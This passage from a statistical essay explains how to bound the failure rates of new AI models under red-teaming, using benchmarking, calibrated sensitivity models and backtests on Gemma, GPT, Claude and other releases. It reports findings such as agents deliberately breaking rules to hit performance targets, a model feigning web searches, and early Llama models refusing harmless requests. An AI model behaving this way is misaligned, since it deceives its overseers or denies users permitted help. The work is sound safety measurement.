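k_D = share of the treatment's variation explained by the hidden factor ÷ share explained by the benchmark covariate

k_Y = share of the outcome's variation explained by the hidden factor ÷ share explained by the benchmark covariate.

All four shares are partial R² values that account for the other recorded covariates but not for the benchmark covariate itself, and those in k_Y also account for the treatment. This puts the hidden factor and the covariate on an equal footing. The share that the bias formula needs for the treatment is then

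R²ₜ = k_D × R²ⱼ ÷ (1 − R²ⱼ),

where R²ⱼ is the benchmark covariate's own share. In the simulation, R²ⱼ is one third and k_D is 1, which gives the correct answer of one half. A longer formula gives an upper limit on the outcome share, and together the two reproduce the true effect of zero.

Huang's method needs a similar correction, but its raw value can err in the other direction. In the running example, the errors from dropping task family have 94% as much variance as the full weights. An analyst who entered 94% as R² would get a bias of 3.0 points and a failure rate of 3.3%. But the formula requires the errors' share of the ideal weights' variance, which is larger than the full weights' variance because the ideal weights also include the hidden factor. Dividing 0.94 by 1 + 0.94 gives the correct share, 48%, which leads to the bias of 0.72 points. A raw benchmark can therefore be too lenient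 or too strict depending on the method, so an analyst can't assume it is cautious.

*Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias* (Basu, 2023) shows that the formulas for formal benchmarking work only if the hidden factor is unrelated to the observed covariates. If it may be related to them, the comparison gives only a lower limit on the hidden factor's strength. For example, knowing that a factor explains at least 5% of the variation doesn't help someone who needs to know that it explains less than 14%.

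Hidden factors are usually related to some of the observed covariates, so analysts apply the method to the part of the hidden factor that those covariates can't predict. This is always mathematically possible, but Basu points out that it makes the judgment harder. In the Darfur example, analysts must judge whether the part of wealth that village, age, occupation and the other covariates fail to predict matters more than gender, rather than whether wealth as a whole does. Few people have reliable intuitions about how much that remaining part matters.

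If expert attackers in red-team data prefer family A, adjusting for task family already accounts for part of the difference in skill, and only the rest can cause further error. Huang makes this point about motivation in the job-training study, since education and previous earnings probably capture part of it. An analyst who compares all of attackers' skill with task family will tend to overstate how much further error skill could cause in such cases.

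Basu also found that the conclusion can depend on the kind of R². For Darfur, a hidden factor as strong as gender explains 12.5% of the remaining variation in attitudes if strength is measured by partial R², and 25.9% if it is measured by total R², which ignores the other covariates. The robustness value is 13.9%, so Basu concludes that the comparison using partial R² rules out a true effect of zero, but the one using total R² doesn't.

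But this reversal comes from the decision rule, not the data. Basu compares only the larger of the two shares with the robustness value. Under the total comparison, the factor explains 0.27% of the variation in injuries, and entering both shares in the full bias formula leaves an estimate of 0.080. The partial comparison leaves 0.075. The finding survives both comparisons. It also passes Basu's own worst-case check, because a factor that strong explains less than the 2.2% of the variation in injuries that the extreme case requires.

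### Building the benchmark into the bound

Most researchers compute the bound first and look for a benchmark afterwards. McClean and colleagues object that this lets them choose a covariate without justifying it, and that they usually treat the benchmark as if it were known exactly. Their calibrated models make the comparison an assumption of the analysis:

hidden confounding ≤ k × measured confounding.

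McClean and colleagues use Γ for the multiple called k here. Measured confounding can be the change in an estimate, in the odds of treatment or in the predicted outcomes when the analyst drops one or more covariates. The simplest version uses the change in the estimate. It assumes that the true effect differs from the estimate by at most k times the largest change from dropping any one covariate. McClean and colleagues acknowledge a drawback, which is that this version doesn't show what would have to change in the world to produce such an error.

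They applied this version to a sample of 5,000 births in Pennsylvania, where mothers' smoking appeared to lower babies' weight by 272 grams, with a 95% confidence interval from 184 to 360. The parents' education was the most important covariate. Dropping it changed the estimate by 47 grams, but the confidence interval for this change ran from 0 to 118 grams.

If 47 grams were exact, a hidden factor would need to be almost six times as strong as education to cancel the whole effect. With sampling error in both the effect and the benchmark included, the confidence interval reaches zero when the hidden factor is about three times as strong as education. For hidden factors more than twice as strong as education, ignoring the benchmark's error made the finding look more robust than it was. For weaker ones, it extended the upper end of the interval slightly too far, because errors in the estimate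 and in the benchmark can partly cancel.

In the running example, the errors reinforce each other. The benchmark of 0.72 points is the drop in family A's share, 40 percentage points, times the 1.8-point gap between the families' failure rates. If family A's true rate is higher than the observed 2%, both the adjusted rate and the benchmark are too low. The table gives the strength, relative to task family, at which the failure rate reaches the developer's limit, treating the attacks as independent:

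| Sampling error included | Strength needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| In the adjusted rate only | 72% |
| In the adjusted rate and the benchmark | 67% |

The last step makes less difference than the first because 5,000 attacks on each family are enough to estimate the gap fairly well. The figures don't account for differences between the four models, which could make the gap between families larger or smaller on the next model.

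Researchers who use a calibrated model still have to choose which covariate to use. McClean and colleagues say that a researcher could pick one that makes the required multiple look impressively large, and they leave it to future work to test which kinds of benchmark perform best on different kinds of data. They also have to assume that measured confounding is greater than zero, because if it were zero, the model would allow no hidden confounding at any value of k.

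The benchmark for model scale in the running example is exactly zero, but it is uncertain because it rests on two large models and two small ones. These data can't rule out that one scale truly fails a percentage point more often than the other. If it does, dropping scale would move the adjusted rate by 0.1 points, because the share of attacks on large variants rises by ten percentage points. A hidden factor about six times as strong as scale would then be enough to bring the failure rate to the limit, whereas with a benchmark of zero, no multiple of scale's strength would be enough.

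## Whether model scale and task family are good yardsticks

Benchmarking assumes that the recorded differences between the old tests and the new use show roughly how large the unrecorded differences are. In the running example, the decision depends on whether the unrecorded factors resemble model scale or task family. Researchers can check this assumption only where they already know the right answer, and the largest such check comes from psychology.

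### Recorded and hidden differences between laboratories

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analyzed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories around the world independently ran the same experiments. The studies cover 65 sites and 25 hypotheses. For each pair of sites that had tested the same hypothesis, they treated one as the source and the other as the target. They predicted the target's result from the source's full data and the recorded traits of the target's participants, then compared the prediction with the target's actual result.

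The difference between two sites' results has a part that the recorded traits explain and a part that remains after reweighting. The researchers put the recorded and the remaining differences on a common scale by dividing each by a standard deviation:

observed shift = √(average over traits of (difference in means ÷ standard deviation)²)

hidden shift = (difference in results after reweighting) ÷ (standard deviation of the outcome after accounting for the traits).

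For example, if the participants at two sites differ by 0.2 standard deviations in age and 0.1 in income, the observed shift is √((0.04 + 0.01) ÷ 2), or 0.16.

Reweighting did not reliably bring the source's estimate closer to the target's result. But the hidden shift was usually no larger than the observed one, a pattern that appeared only once the researchers had standardized both. They therefore proposed using the observed shift as a limit on the hidden one:

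adjusted estimate ± observed shift × standard deviation of the outcome after accounting for the traits.

They compared several kinds of interval, each meant to contain the target site's result 95% of the time:

| Assumption behind the interval | How often it contained the target's result |
|---|---|
| The two sites do not differ | Too rarely |
| Recorded traits explain every difference | Still too rarely |
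| The hidden shift is no larger than the observed one | Usually |
| The ratio of hidden to observed shift is the same as for other hypotheses at these sites | About as often as intended |

The intervals in the last row were also much shorter than those in the third. Even those in the third row were shorter than worst-case intervals, although the researchers gave the worst-case method an unrealistic advantage by setting its limit with data from all the sites. The recorded traits were therefore poor for correcting the estimates but good for judging how wrong the corrected estimates might be, which is what benchmarking requires.

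The same rule gives a useless bound in the running example. Family A's share of attacks differs by 0.8 standard deviations between the old tests and the new use, and the share on large variants differs by 0.2, so the observed shift is 0.58. The standard deviation of failures after accounting for both covariates is 10.4 percentage points. The upper limit on the failure rate is 0.38% + 0.58 × 10.4%, or 6.4%. To keep the failure rate below 1%, the hidden shift would have to be less than about a tenth of the observed one. The standard deviation of a rare failure is many times its average, so a shift that is modest for a psychology result is very large for an attack success rate. Like the other benchmarks, the observed shift would fall to zero if the developer had matched the old tests to the expected use.

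### The random-shift model

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler explain their finding with a model of how two populations come to differ. The model divides all possible cases, including their unrecorded features, into many small groups of equal size. Each group then becomes somewhat more or less common in the target, by an independent random factor. Since these changes favor no particular direction, they affect recorded and unrecorded features alike.

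When the groups are small enough, the difference between the source and target averages of any feature approximately follows a bell curve. In *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, a later extension of this work, Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026) give its variance as

(1/n_source + 1/n_target + δ²) × variance of the feature.

The first two terms are ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow. The third, δ², is the variance of the random factors divided by the number of groups, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. Because the same δ applies to every feature, an analyst can estimate it from the covariates and use it for the outcome, which is not yet observed in the target. The hidden shift tends to be the smaller of the two because part of an experiment's outcome depends on things the random changes do not affect, such as which participants received the treatment.

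Suppose the new model's attacks fall into 10,000 equally common kinds, of which 38 cause failures. If each kind's frequency varies independently, typically by 50% up or down, most of the changes cancel out, and the failure rate of 0.38% typically moves by only 0.03 percentage points. If all 38 become 50% more common together, the failure rate rises by 0.19 points to 0.57%. The marginal sensitivity model with a Γ of 1.5 allows for this second case, which would be extremely unlikely under the random-shift model.

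### Whether a new model generation changes at random

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler restrict their conclusions to natural shifts, in which many small things differ by accident and nobody manipulates the cases. They also assume overlap. Replication projects fit this description well, because the laboratories were trying to run the same experiment. The leader of one of the two projects invited sites where theory suggested the original finding would replicate.

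A new model generation fits it badly. Its developer has usually trained it to resist the attacks that worked on the previous one, and attackers look for whatever still works. Both changes target the failures themselves, so failure rates for the 38 dangerous kinds of attack are likely to move together. Training lowers the failure rate and attackers' adaptation raises it, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

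Some changes in red-teaming may be closer to random. If the same team repeats its tests a month later on a model with only minor retraining, the requests will differ in many small ways that nobody chose. Ordinary users' wording may also drift like this. In these cases, the psychology results somewhat support the idea that hidden changes are no larger than recorded ones.

Jin and Rothenhäusler also model deliberate change. Some recorded covariates first shift systematically, as when a hospital specializes in older patients, and random changes then affect everything else. Their method reweights for the systematic shift and widens the interval for the random changes. They tried it on 13 groups of participants that other researchers had chosen to differ from one another. The method's intervals contained the right answer at least as often as intended for every group, while a standard method that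 adjusted only for covariates often fell short.

They also used census data to predict the share of people in one US state who earn more than $50,000 from data on another state. The new intervals were more reliable than those from reweighting alone, but they still missed the true share too often for several states, including California, New York and Tennessee. The state samples are so large that sampling error adds almost nothing to the width of an interval, so underestimating the shift makes the interval too narrow. The same is true of large red-team data sets. Jin and Rothenhäusler suggest that the outcome may have shifted more than the covariates did. An analyst could test how much this matters by using a larger δ for the outcome.

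Their method also checks whether the systematic part is complete. After adjusting for the covariates that changed systematically, the analyst measures how much each remaining covariate still differs between source and target. With 20 covariates left to check, a difference of more than about three standard errors suggests that something systematic remains. The standard errors include δ, which the analyst estimates by averaging over many features. The developer in the running example has only two covariates and chose the mix of both in the old tests, so nothing is left for estimating δ.

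Even with many covariates, the check would not cover an unannounced change in safety training, which is the change that matters most here. Jin and Rothenhäusler treat systematic changes as recorded and unrecorded changes as random, but this change is both systematic and unrecorded. The psychology evidence alone therefore can't justify a benchmark for a new model generation, and the developer needs direct evidence about how scale and task family relate to failures.

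### Scale and capability

Capability predicts attack success, but it has to be measured for both the attacking model and the target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, covering 29 targets. They gave every attacker the same 50 harmful requests and ran four automated methods that imitate human red-teamers. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any of up to 25 tries worked, and kept the best method's result for each pair, so these success rates are much higher than rates per attempt.

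They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many academic subjects. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and attacks succeeded less often against more capable targets. This decline was gradual for targets that scored below the strongest attacker, which scored about 62%, and steep for targets that scored above it.

To describe this with one number, Panfilov and colleagues converted each test score to its logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's. The median line across their targets is

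logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79.

This gives the following predicted success rates for two levels of capability:

| | Target scores 62% | Target scores 80% |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker scores 62%** | 31% | 9% |
| **Attacker scores 80%** | 68% | 31% |

If attackers and targets improve together, the success rate stays at 31%. An analyst who had recorded only the targets' capability would see no relationship between capability and failures and would get a benchmark of zero, even though the capability of both attackers and targets matters a great deal. Against the stronger target, the better attacker succeeds about 3.6 times as often as the weaker one, which is more than the running example's breaking point of 2.6.

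If the same slope held for failures as rare as the developer's, an increase in the attackers' score from 62% to 74% would raise the failure rate from 0.38% to 1%. This only illustrates how sensitive the forecast could be, because the study's success rates are much higher than the developer's. Still, it suggests that a developer should record how capable the attackers were and state an assumption about how capable they will be when the new model is in use. Attack success was more closely related to scores in social-science subjects than in science and engineering, so an overall score may hide some of the relevant difference between attackers.

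Two results favor capability as a guide. After Panfilov and colleagues excluded four early Llama models from Meta, capability explained 83% of the variation across targets in the highest success rate that any attacker achieved. The curve they fitted to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models also predicted results well for newer and more capable models from OpenAI and Google that they had not used in the fitting. But success rates against the most capable targets were low, and a curve can look accurate there while being wrong by a factor of three, because 1% and 3% are close together on a scale that runs to 100%. An error of that size would be enough to take the running example over its limit.

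The four excluded models matter more for a sensitivity analysis than for a trend line. They resisted attacks much better than expected from their capability, probably because of their safety training. Panfilov and colleagues note that the Llama 2 models are known for refusing even some harmless requests, and that Llama3-8b seems to have been trained to resist attacks. Later Llama models returned to the general trend, so a forecast based on the early ones and adjusted for capability would have underestimated how often the later ones failed.

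Safety training was thus a factor that scale and capability did not measure. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the amount of computing power used for it might predict robustness better, but developers rarely disclose this, so an outside analyst can't use it as a covariate. The developer in the running example can, since it has its own training records.

Another problem with model size is that it can affect failures in opposite directions. Panfilov and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that one kind of automated attack succeeded less often against larger Qwen2.5 models. They also cite a study in which capable models refused more consistently, while weaker ones often lacked the skill to produce anything harmful. If a larger model refuses more often but is more useful to an attacker when it complies, the two effects can offset each other. That could be why large and small variants fail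 equally often in the running example, though with two models of each size it could just as easily be chance. If the effects do offset each other, a change that affected only refusals could alter the failure rate even though size appears not to.

Scale is a weak basis for saying that hidden changes are small. A large benchmark from scale would show that differences between models can matter a lot. But a benchmark near zero could mean that such differences are harmless, that two effects canceled out, that attackers improved along with the models, or that there were too few models to tell.

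### Task family

Task family predicts failures much better than scale does in the running example. The developer can use task family on a new model only if the gap between the families persists, and there are reasons to doubt that it always will.

Developers differ in what they train their models to refuse. Panfilov and colleagues note that DeepSeek's models are better aligned to requests about region-specific matters. A task family that is safe on one developer's models may therefore be dangerous on another's. The pattern can also change between models from the same developer. In Franco's tests, Fable 5.1 failed more often than Fable 5 overall but less often in one category of harm. In OpenAI's forecasting study, some kinds of misbehavior changed more than others.

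A persistent ranking would not be enough anyway. Suppose family A still fails 2% of the time on the new model, but family B's rate rises from 0.2% to 0.89%. Family A is still more than twice as dangerous, yet the overall failure rate is

10% × 2% + 90% × 0.89% = 0.20% + 0.80% = 1.00%,

which is the developer's limit. Family B makes up nine-tenths of the expected attacks, so the forecast depends heavily on that family staying as safe as it was. If the two families swapped failure rates, the overall rate would be 1.82%.

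The developer can look for such changes in its own records, because each of the four old models faced both families. A large model with average results would have 30 failures in 1,500 family A attacks and three in 1,500 family B attacks, which is enough to be confident that family A is more dangerous on that model. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two failure rates runs from about 3 to about 50, so the ratio could differ a lot between models without the developer noticing. More family B attacks on each old model would narrow the interval more than further family A attacks would, because the family A failure rate is already much better known.

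These doubts apply both to adjusting the failure rate by task family and to using task family as a benchmark. It is a reasonable benchmark for attackers' skill, language or wording, which, like task family, vary between attempts, but not for a change in training that makes every family more dangerous at once.

### Benchmarks checked against known answers

A benchmark can also mislead when researchers have plenty of data and an experiment to compare it with. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon compared estimates from users who chose to turn on a new Windows feature with the results of a randomized experiment. They also calculated robustness values, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between a hidden factor's effects on adoption and on the outcome.

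| | General performance | Targeted performance |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate compared with the experiment | Matched it | 54% decline instead of 43% |
| Robustness value | 1.31% | 74.8% |

The correct estimate looked fragile and the biased one looked very robust because the robustness value measured how strong a hidden factor would have to be to reduce each effect to zero. The effect on general performance was real but so small that a weak hidden factor could have erased it. No plausible factor could have erased the much larger effect on targeted performance, but one could still have exaggerated it by 11 percentage points.

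Young and Dillon then looked for a benchmark for the strength of a hidden factor. The recorded covariates explained almost none of the variation in targeted performance, so a hidden factor like any of them would have seemed harmless. They therefore took a stronger benchmark from the other outcome, for which total device usage was the strongest covariate. A hidden factor of that strength would have moved the estimate by only about one percentage point, from just over 53% to just over 52%. The actual error was roughly ten times larger than that shift.

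An analyst would have been right about whether the feature reduced the targeted outcome, but would have wrongly concluded that the reduction was greater than 50%, even after allowing for a hidden factor as strong as the benchmark. Size also matters in a red-team forecast, because the developer wants to know whether the failure rate is below 1%, not just whether it is above zero. Young and Dillon recommend testing estimates against thresholds other than zero when the size of an effect matters.

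The benchmark for general performance erred in the other direction. A hidden factor like device usage seemed able to erase the effect, but only if its correlation was 0.5, as assumed. The correlation for device usage itself was about 0.1, which would have caused far less bias. Some other checks have been more encouraging. Young and Dillon point to a reanalysis of a well-known job-training data set in which the estimates that looked most fragile were also the most biased. In Huang's job-training example, the more robust of the two predictions was also the more accurate. These cases show that benchmarks can be informative, but an analyst can't tell from the benchmark alone whether it will be informative in a new case.

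Young and Dillon also advise checking how well the recorded covariates predict the outcome. They use the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For targeted performance among devices with the feature, the AUC was 0.54, a sign that the records might be missing something important.

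This check suits red-teaming because, unlike R², the AUC doesn't shrink just because failures are rare. In the running example, task family explains only 0.7% of the variation in failures, but its AUC is 0.71, compared with 0.50 for scale. Task family is therefore the more defensible benchmark, and using it, the old results are not enough to show that the new model is within its 1% limit.

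## Testing the bound on past model releases

A developer with several past releases can check whether a benchmark would have worked before, which forecasters call a backtest. The analyst treats an already tested model as if it were new, bounds its failure rate using only the results on older models, and compares the bound with the measured rate.

### How to run the test

For each past change of model, the analyst adjusts the older results to the newer model's mix of recorded covariates, as in a real forecast. Call the adjusted rate p and the newer model's measured rate q. The implied Γ is the smallest Γ whose range includes q. If the failure rate rose,

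implied Γ = the larger of q ÷ p and (1 − p) ÷ (1 − q).

If the failure rate fell, p and q are swapped. When the two rates add up to less than 100%, the ratio of the failure rates is the larger of the two ratios, so for rare failures the implied Γ is the higher failure rate divided by the lower one. The analyst should also note the direction of each change, because only a rise can push a model over a safety limit.

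The analyst then compares the implied Γ with the benchmark. If the rate rose and the implied Γ is larger than the benchmark, the bound would have failed. The analyst has to choose the benchmark before looking at the newer results, because afterward it is easy to find a covariate that happens to fit.

Suppose the developer's four earlier models came out in two generations, each with a large and a small variant. Attacks from family A succeeded 1.6% of the time on the older generation and 2.4% on the newer one. Attacks from family B succeeded 0.16% and 0.24% of the time. With the expected mix of 10% family A and 90% family B, the adjusted rates are 0.30% and 0.46%, so the implied Γ is 1.5. The benchmark for scale, a Γ of 1.33, would have put the upper limit for the newer generation at 0.41%, below the actual rate of 0.46%. The benchmark for task family, a Γ of 5, would have given a limit of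 1.5%, more than three times the actual rate.

But the two generations produced only 44 and 66 failures. If the attacks are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the adjusted rates runs from about 0.8 to 2.8, which includes both no change (a ratio of 1) and a rise beyond the breaking point of 2.6.

*Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023) describes a similar method in medicine, which uses randomized trials to find a lower bound on Γ in observational studies. The implied Γ is also a lower bound, because hidden changes can cancel out, so a low value doesn't show that little changed. For example, if one unrecorded type of attack becomes three times as common while an equally dangerous type becomes rarer, the failure rate may stay the same, and the implied Γ would then be 1.

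### Four generations of Gemma

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Gemma, a family of Google models whose weights are public. Each model received the same 400 harmful requests once, and another AI model judged the replies.

| Model | Attack success rate | Implied Γ from the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 5.2% | |
| Gemma 2 | 5.2% | 1.0 |
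| Gemma 3 | 11.3% | 2.2 (rise) |
| Gemma 4 | 4.6% | 2.5 (fall) |

The rate of successful attacks more than doubled from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. With about 21 successful attacks on Gemma 2 and 45 on Gemma 3, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is roughly 1.3 to 3.5. A team that had run a backtest after Gemma 2 would have found an implied Γ of 1.0 and might have concluded that old results carry over almost perfectly.

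Comparing only Gemma 1 with Gemma 4 would give an implied Γ of 1.1 and miss both large changes. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found the same problem in a study of security flaws in AI-written code. For three developers' models, the gap between how often code worked and how often it was secure widened in the middle version and narrowed again by the newest. Comparing the first and last versions would have shown only the narrowing.

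None of the usual benchmarks would have predicted the rise at Gemma 3. Every model received the same requests, so a benchmark based on the mix of requests gives a Γ of 1. Model size would not have predicted the rise either. The four models have 7, 9, 12 and 31 billion parameters, and the 12-billion-parameter model had the highest failure rate while the largest had the lowest.

 

Mitra also ran an automated search that evolved new attacks against each model, three times per model. By that measure the overall success rate rose from 19.0% on Gemma 2 to 33.7% on Gemma 3, an implied Γ of 1.8. The changes within single categories of harm were often larger:

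| Category | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Implied Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 16.7% | 79.6% | 4.8 (rise) |
| General harm | 4.2% | 16.7% | 4.0 (rise) |
| Cybercrime | 47.2% | 83.3% | 3.2 (rise) |
| Chemical and biological | 7.4% | 15.7% | 2.1 (rise) |
| Harassment | 0% | 2.8% | Infinite (rise) |
| Copyright | 34.3% | 15.7% | 2.2 (fall) |
| Illegal activity | 21.3% | 15.7% | 1.4 (fall) |

For cybercrime, the two success rates add up to more than 100%, so the implied Γ comes from the failure rate, which fell from 52.8% to 16.7%, a factor of 3.2. The success rate rose by a factor of only 1.8.

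The infinite value for harassment means little, because it comes from dividing by Gemma 2's observed rate of zero. The search kept at most 36 attacks per category in each run, so 2.8% corresponds to one success per run. Gemma 2 had no successes in up to 108 attacks, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 2.7%. If its true rate was that high, the rate hardly changed between models. As with the bound itself, the analyst should replace a rate of zero with an upper limit before dividing.

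These category figures are weak evidence in other ways. Three runs per model are too few for any difference to reach statistical significance, and the runs varied widely. Gemma 2's overall rate was 9.7% in one run and 30.6% in another, so the implied Γ could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.6 depending on which runs an analyst pairs. The judge was a small model, and when a larger one checked 46 replies that the judge had labeled harmful, it agreed on 34. Over all 52 replies in the check, the two judges' verdicts on harm agreed little more than by chance (κ = 0.15). The first version of the study counted every reply that was not a refusal as a success, so summaries based on it give much higher rates.

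The search also produced different attacks for each model, so the category rates aren't directly comparable across models. When Mitra replayed old attacks on Gemma 3, at most 6.7% succeeded, whichever generation they came from. The attacks evolved against Gemma 2 had succeeded 19.0% of the time on that model, so a team that only replayed them would have concluded that Gemma 3 was about three times safer. But attacks evolved against Gemma 3 itself succeeded 33.7% of the time. The search keeps attacks that work on one model, and many of them stop working on the next. In a backtest, a fixed set of attacks selected for their success on the old model will therefore tend to make the new one look safe.

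### Changes in other model families

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested two generations of models from four developers on the same 726 prompts. Professional red-teamers wrote the prompts, half of which included an image, and people rated how harmful the replies were. The table uses the success rates from the study's appendix.

| Change of model | Old rate | New rate | Implied Γ, all prompts | With images | Text only |
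|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19% | 27% | 1.4 (rise) | 3.0 (rise) | 1.2 (fall) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 9% | 19% | 2.1 (rise) | 3.8 (rise) | 1.7 (rise) |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% | 1.2 (fall) | 1.3 (fall) | 1.1 (fall) |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% | 1.1 (fall) | 1.3 (fall) | 1.1 (rise) |

The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 looks small overall because two opposite changes partly canceled out. Attacks with images became three times as successful, while text-only attacks became slightly less successful. A developer whose customers mostly upload images would have needed a Γ of about 3, not 1.4.

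These values are uncertain for reasons unrelated to the models. In their main text, Ford and colleagues give much lower rates for two of the older models: 6.7% with images and 4.3% without for GPT-4o, and under 3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. With those figures, the implied Γ would be about 5 for GPT and more than 6 for Claude. The number of annotators also fell from 17 in the first round to 12 in the second, so differences in rater strictness may explain part of any change. However, the newer GPT and Claude models refused outright less often, which is consistent with a real rise in the rates.

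Franco's tests of three Anthropic models, in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, give an implied Γ of 2.1 for the fall in attack success from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and 3.0 for the rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The rise was uneven across the two families of attacks. One went from 33 successes in 7,826 attempts to 597, an implied Γ of 18, while the other had an implied Γ of 1.7. Fable 5.1 also faced a newer attacking model, so the values for the rise reflect changes in both attacker and target. This is partly an advantage for forecasting, because real attackers will also have better tools when the next model comes out.

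The scoring rule affects the implied Γ even when the analyst uses the same rule for both models. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the implied Γ is 2.2 if any one of Franco's five judges can call a reply harmful, and 5.0 if all five have to agree. A developer therefore has to run the backtest with the same definition of failure as its safety limit.

The widest set of comparisons comes from tests without attackers. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents in 40 work scenarios, each in two wordings, where breaking a rule would help them reach a performance target. It measured how often the agents deliberately broke a rule and compared nine models with their predecessors.

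| Model family | Old rate | New rate | Implied Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 6.3% | 21.2% | 3.4 (rise) |
| Grok | 40.0% | 62.8% | 1.6 (rise) |
| Qwen, small | 39.2% | 43.8% | 1.1 (rise) |
| Kimi | 32.5% | 33.8% | 1.0 (rise) |
| Gemini Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% | 1.3 (fall) |
| Qwen, large | 35.4% | 28.8% | 1.2 (fall) |
| GLM | 30.4% | 25.0% | 1.2 (fall) |
| MiniMax | 42.5% | 35.9% | 1.2 (fall) |
| Claude Opus | 1.3% | 0% | Infinite (fall) |

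The infinite value again comes from a single failure. The older Claude model failed in one of 80 runs, and the newer one failed in none. Most of the other changes are small, and only the rises for GPT and Grok are clearly larger than chance would explain.

This study also allows a rough test of model scale as a benchmark, because Li and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model from the same generation in two families. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model broke rules in 28.8% of runs and the larger one in 36.2%. Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.6 model broke rules in 43.8% of runs and the larger one in 28.8%. Switching completely from one size to the other would imply a Γ of 1.3 for gpt-oss and 1.5 for Qwen3.6. These values measure how much failures vary with size, whereas the scale benchmark in the running example measures how much the mix of sizes changes. A Γ of 1.5 would have covered six of the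 nine changes of generation, but not the rises for GPT and Grok, which were the two that mattered.

Newer models are often safer, sometimes by a wide margin. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, compared models on matched combinations of task and agent software, running each combination four times. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, 227 of 719 combinations stopped producing any harm and seven started producing it. The share with at least one harmful run fell from 56% to 25%, an implied Γ of 2.2. Between two versions of Qwen, the share fell from 86% to 48%, an implied Γ of 3.7. A developer who used these values as an upper limit on future rises would be using improvements to estimate how much worse a model could get. But the values show that a failure rate can change this much in one generation, and the older results would not have indicated the direction.

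### OpenAI's forecasts and real use

All these studies measured failures in tests. Williams and colleagues measured them in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. For nine kinds of disallowed content, they give the real rates at all four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which makes 27 changes in total:

| Change of model | Median change, either direction | Largest rise | Rises above 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
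| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 3 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 1 of 9 |

The last column uses the breaking point from the running example. The typical change was modest, but in two of the three releases at least one rate rose enough that it would have put the developer over its limit. The published rates are not adjusted for the mix of conversations, so these values include changes in what people asked for as well as changes in the model.

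The rises of 17.9 and 5.6 both concern extremist content, which was extremely rare. Its rate went from 0.8 to 4.6 cases per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and in a sample of about 200,000 conversations, 0.8 per 100,000 is only about two cases. Williams and colleagues add half a case to each count before dividing, to keep such ratios finite. This is sensible for any backtest, but ratios based on so few cases are still imprecise.

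A team using this history to set Γ for GPT-5.4 could have chosen 1.7, the largest rise at the previous release. That would have been too low for extremism and for hate speech, which rose by a factor of 2.2. The largest rise at any earlier release, 17.9, would have covered every category, but the limits would have been too loose to be of much use. For harassment, the limit would have risen from 56 to about 1,000 cases per 100,000, when the real rate was 63.

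Williams and colleagues ran the new model on old conversations before its release, which gave them better information than old rates. Their simulation was closer than an assumption of no change mainly where rates had changed. When they scored all the forecasts by how probable they had made the real outcomes, the simulation did no better on average. The simulation had scored better in an earlier version of the analysis, until the team found that someone had copied one of the old rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

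Over three releases and 60 forecasts, most predictions fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4, of how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, was off by a factor of 21. The real rate rose from 11.0 cases per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 35.2 with GPT-5.4, so assuming no change would have been off by a factor of only 3.2.

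To find the source of such errors, the team ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations after the release. Any difference between the simulated and real rates must come from the test environment, because the model and the conversations are the same. To isolate the effect of changing traffic, the team then compared simulations using GPT-5.4's conversations with simulations using GPT-5.2's. The test environment caused most of the largest errors.

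In a bound on the failure rate, Γ may therefore have to cover the test setup as well as the model and its users. A Γ of 2.5 would have covered the change in traffic, but the forecast as a whole needed a Γ of 21. Improving the environment is the better remedy, and OpenAI considers it easier than predicting how people will use a new model.

The comparison closest to red-teaming is the least encouraging. OpenAI also tests its models on difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Among the nine kinds of disallowed content, 13 of the 27 changes in the real rate were by a factor of at least 1.5. Results on the difficult prompts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in seven of those 13 cases, compared with 12 for the simulation. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 failed a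 single test. The difficult prompts might better predict deliberate attacks, which these data don't measure.

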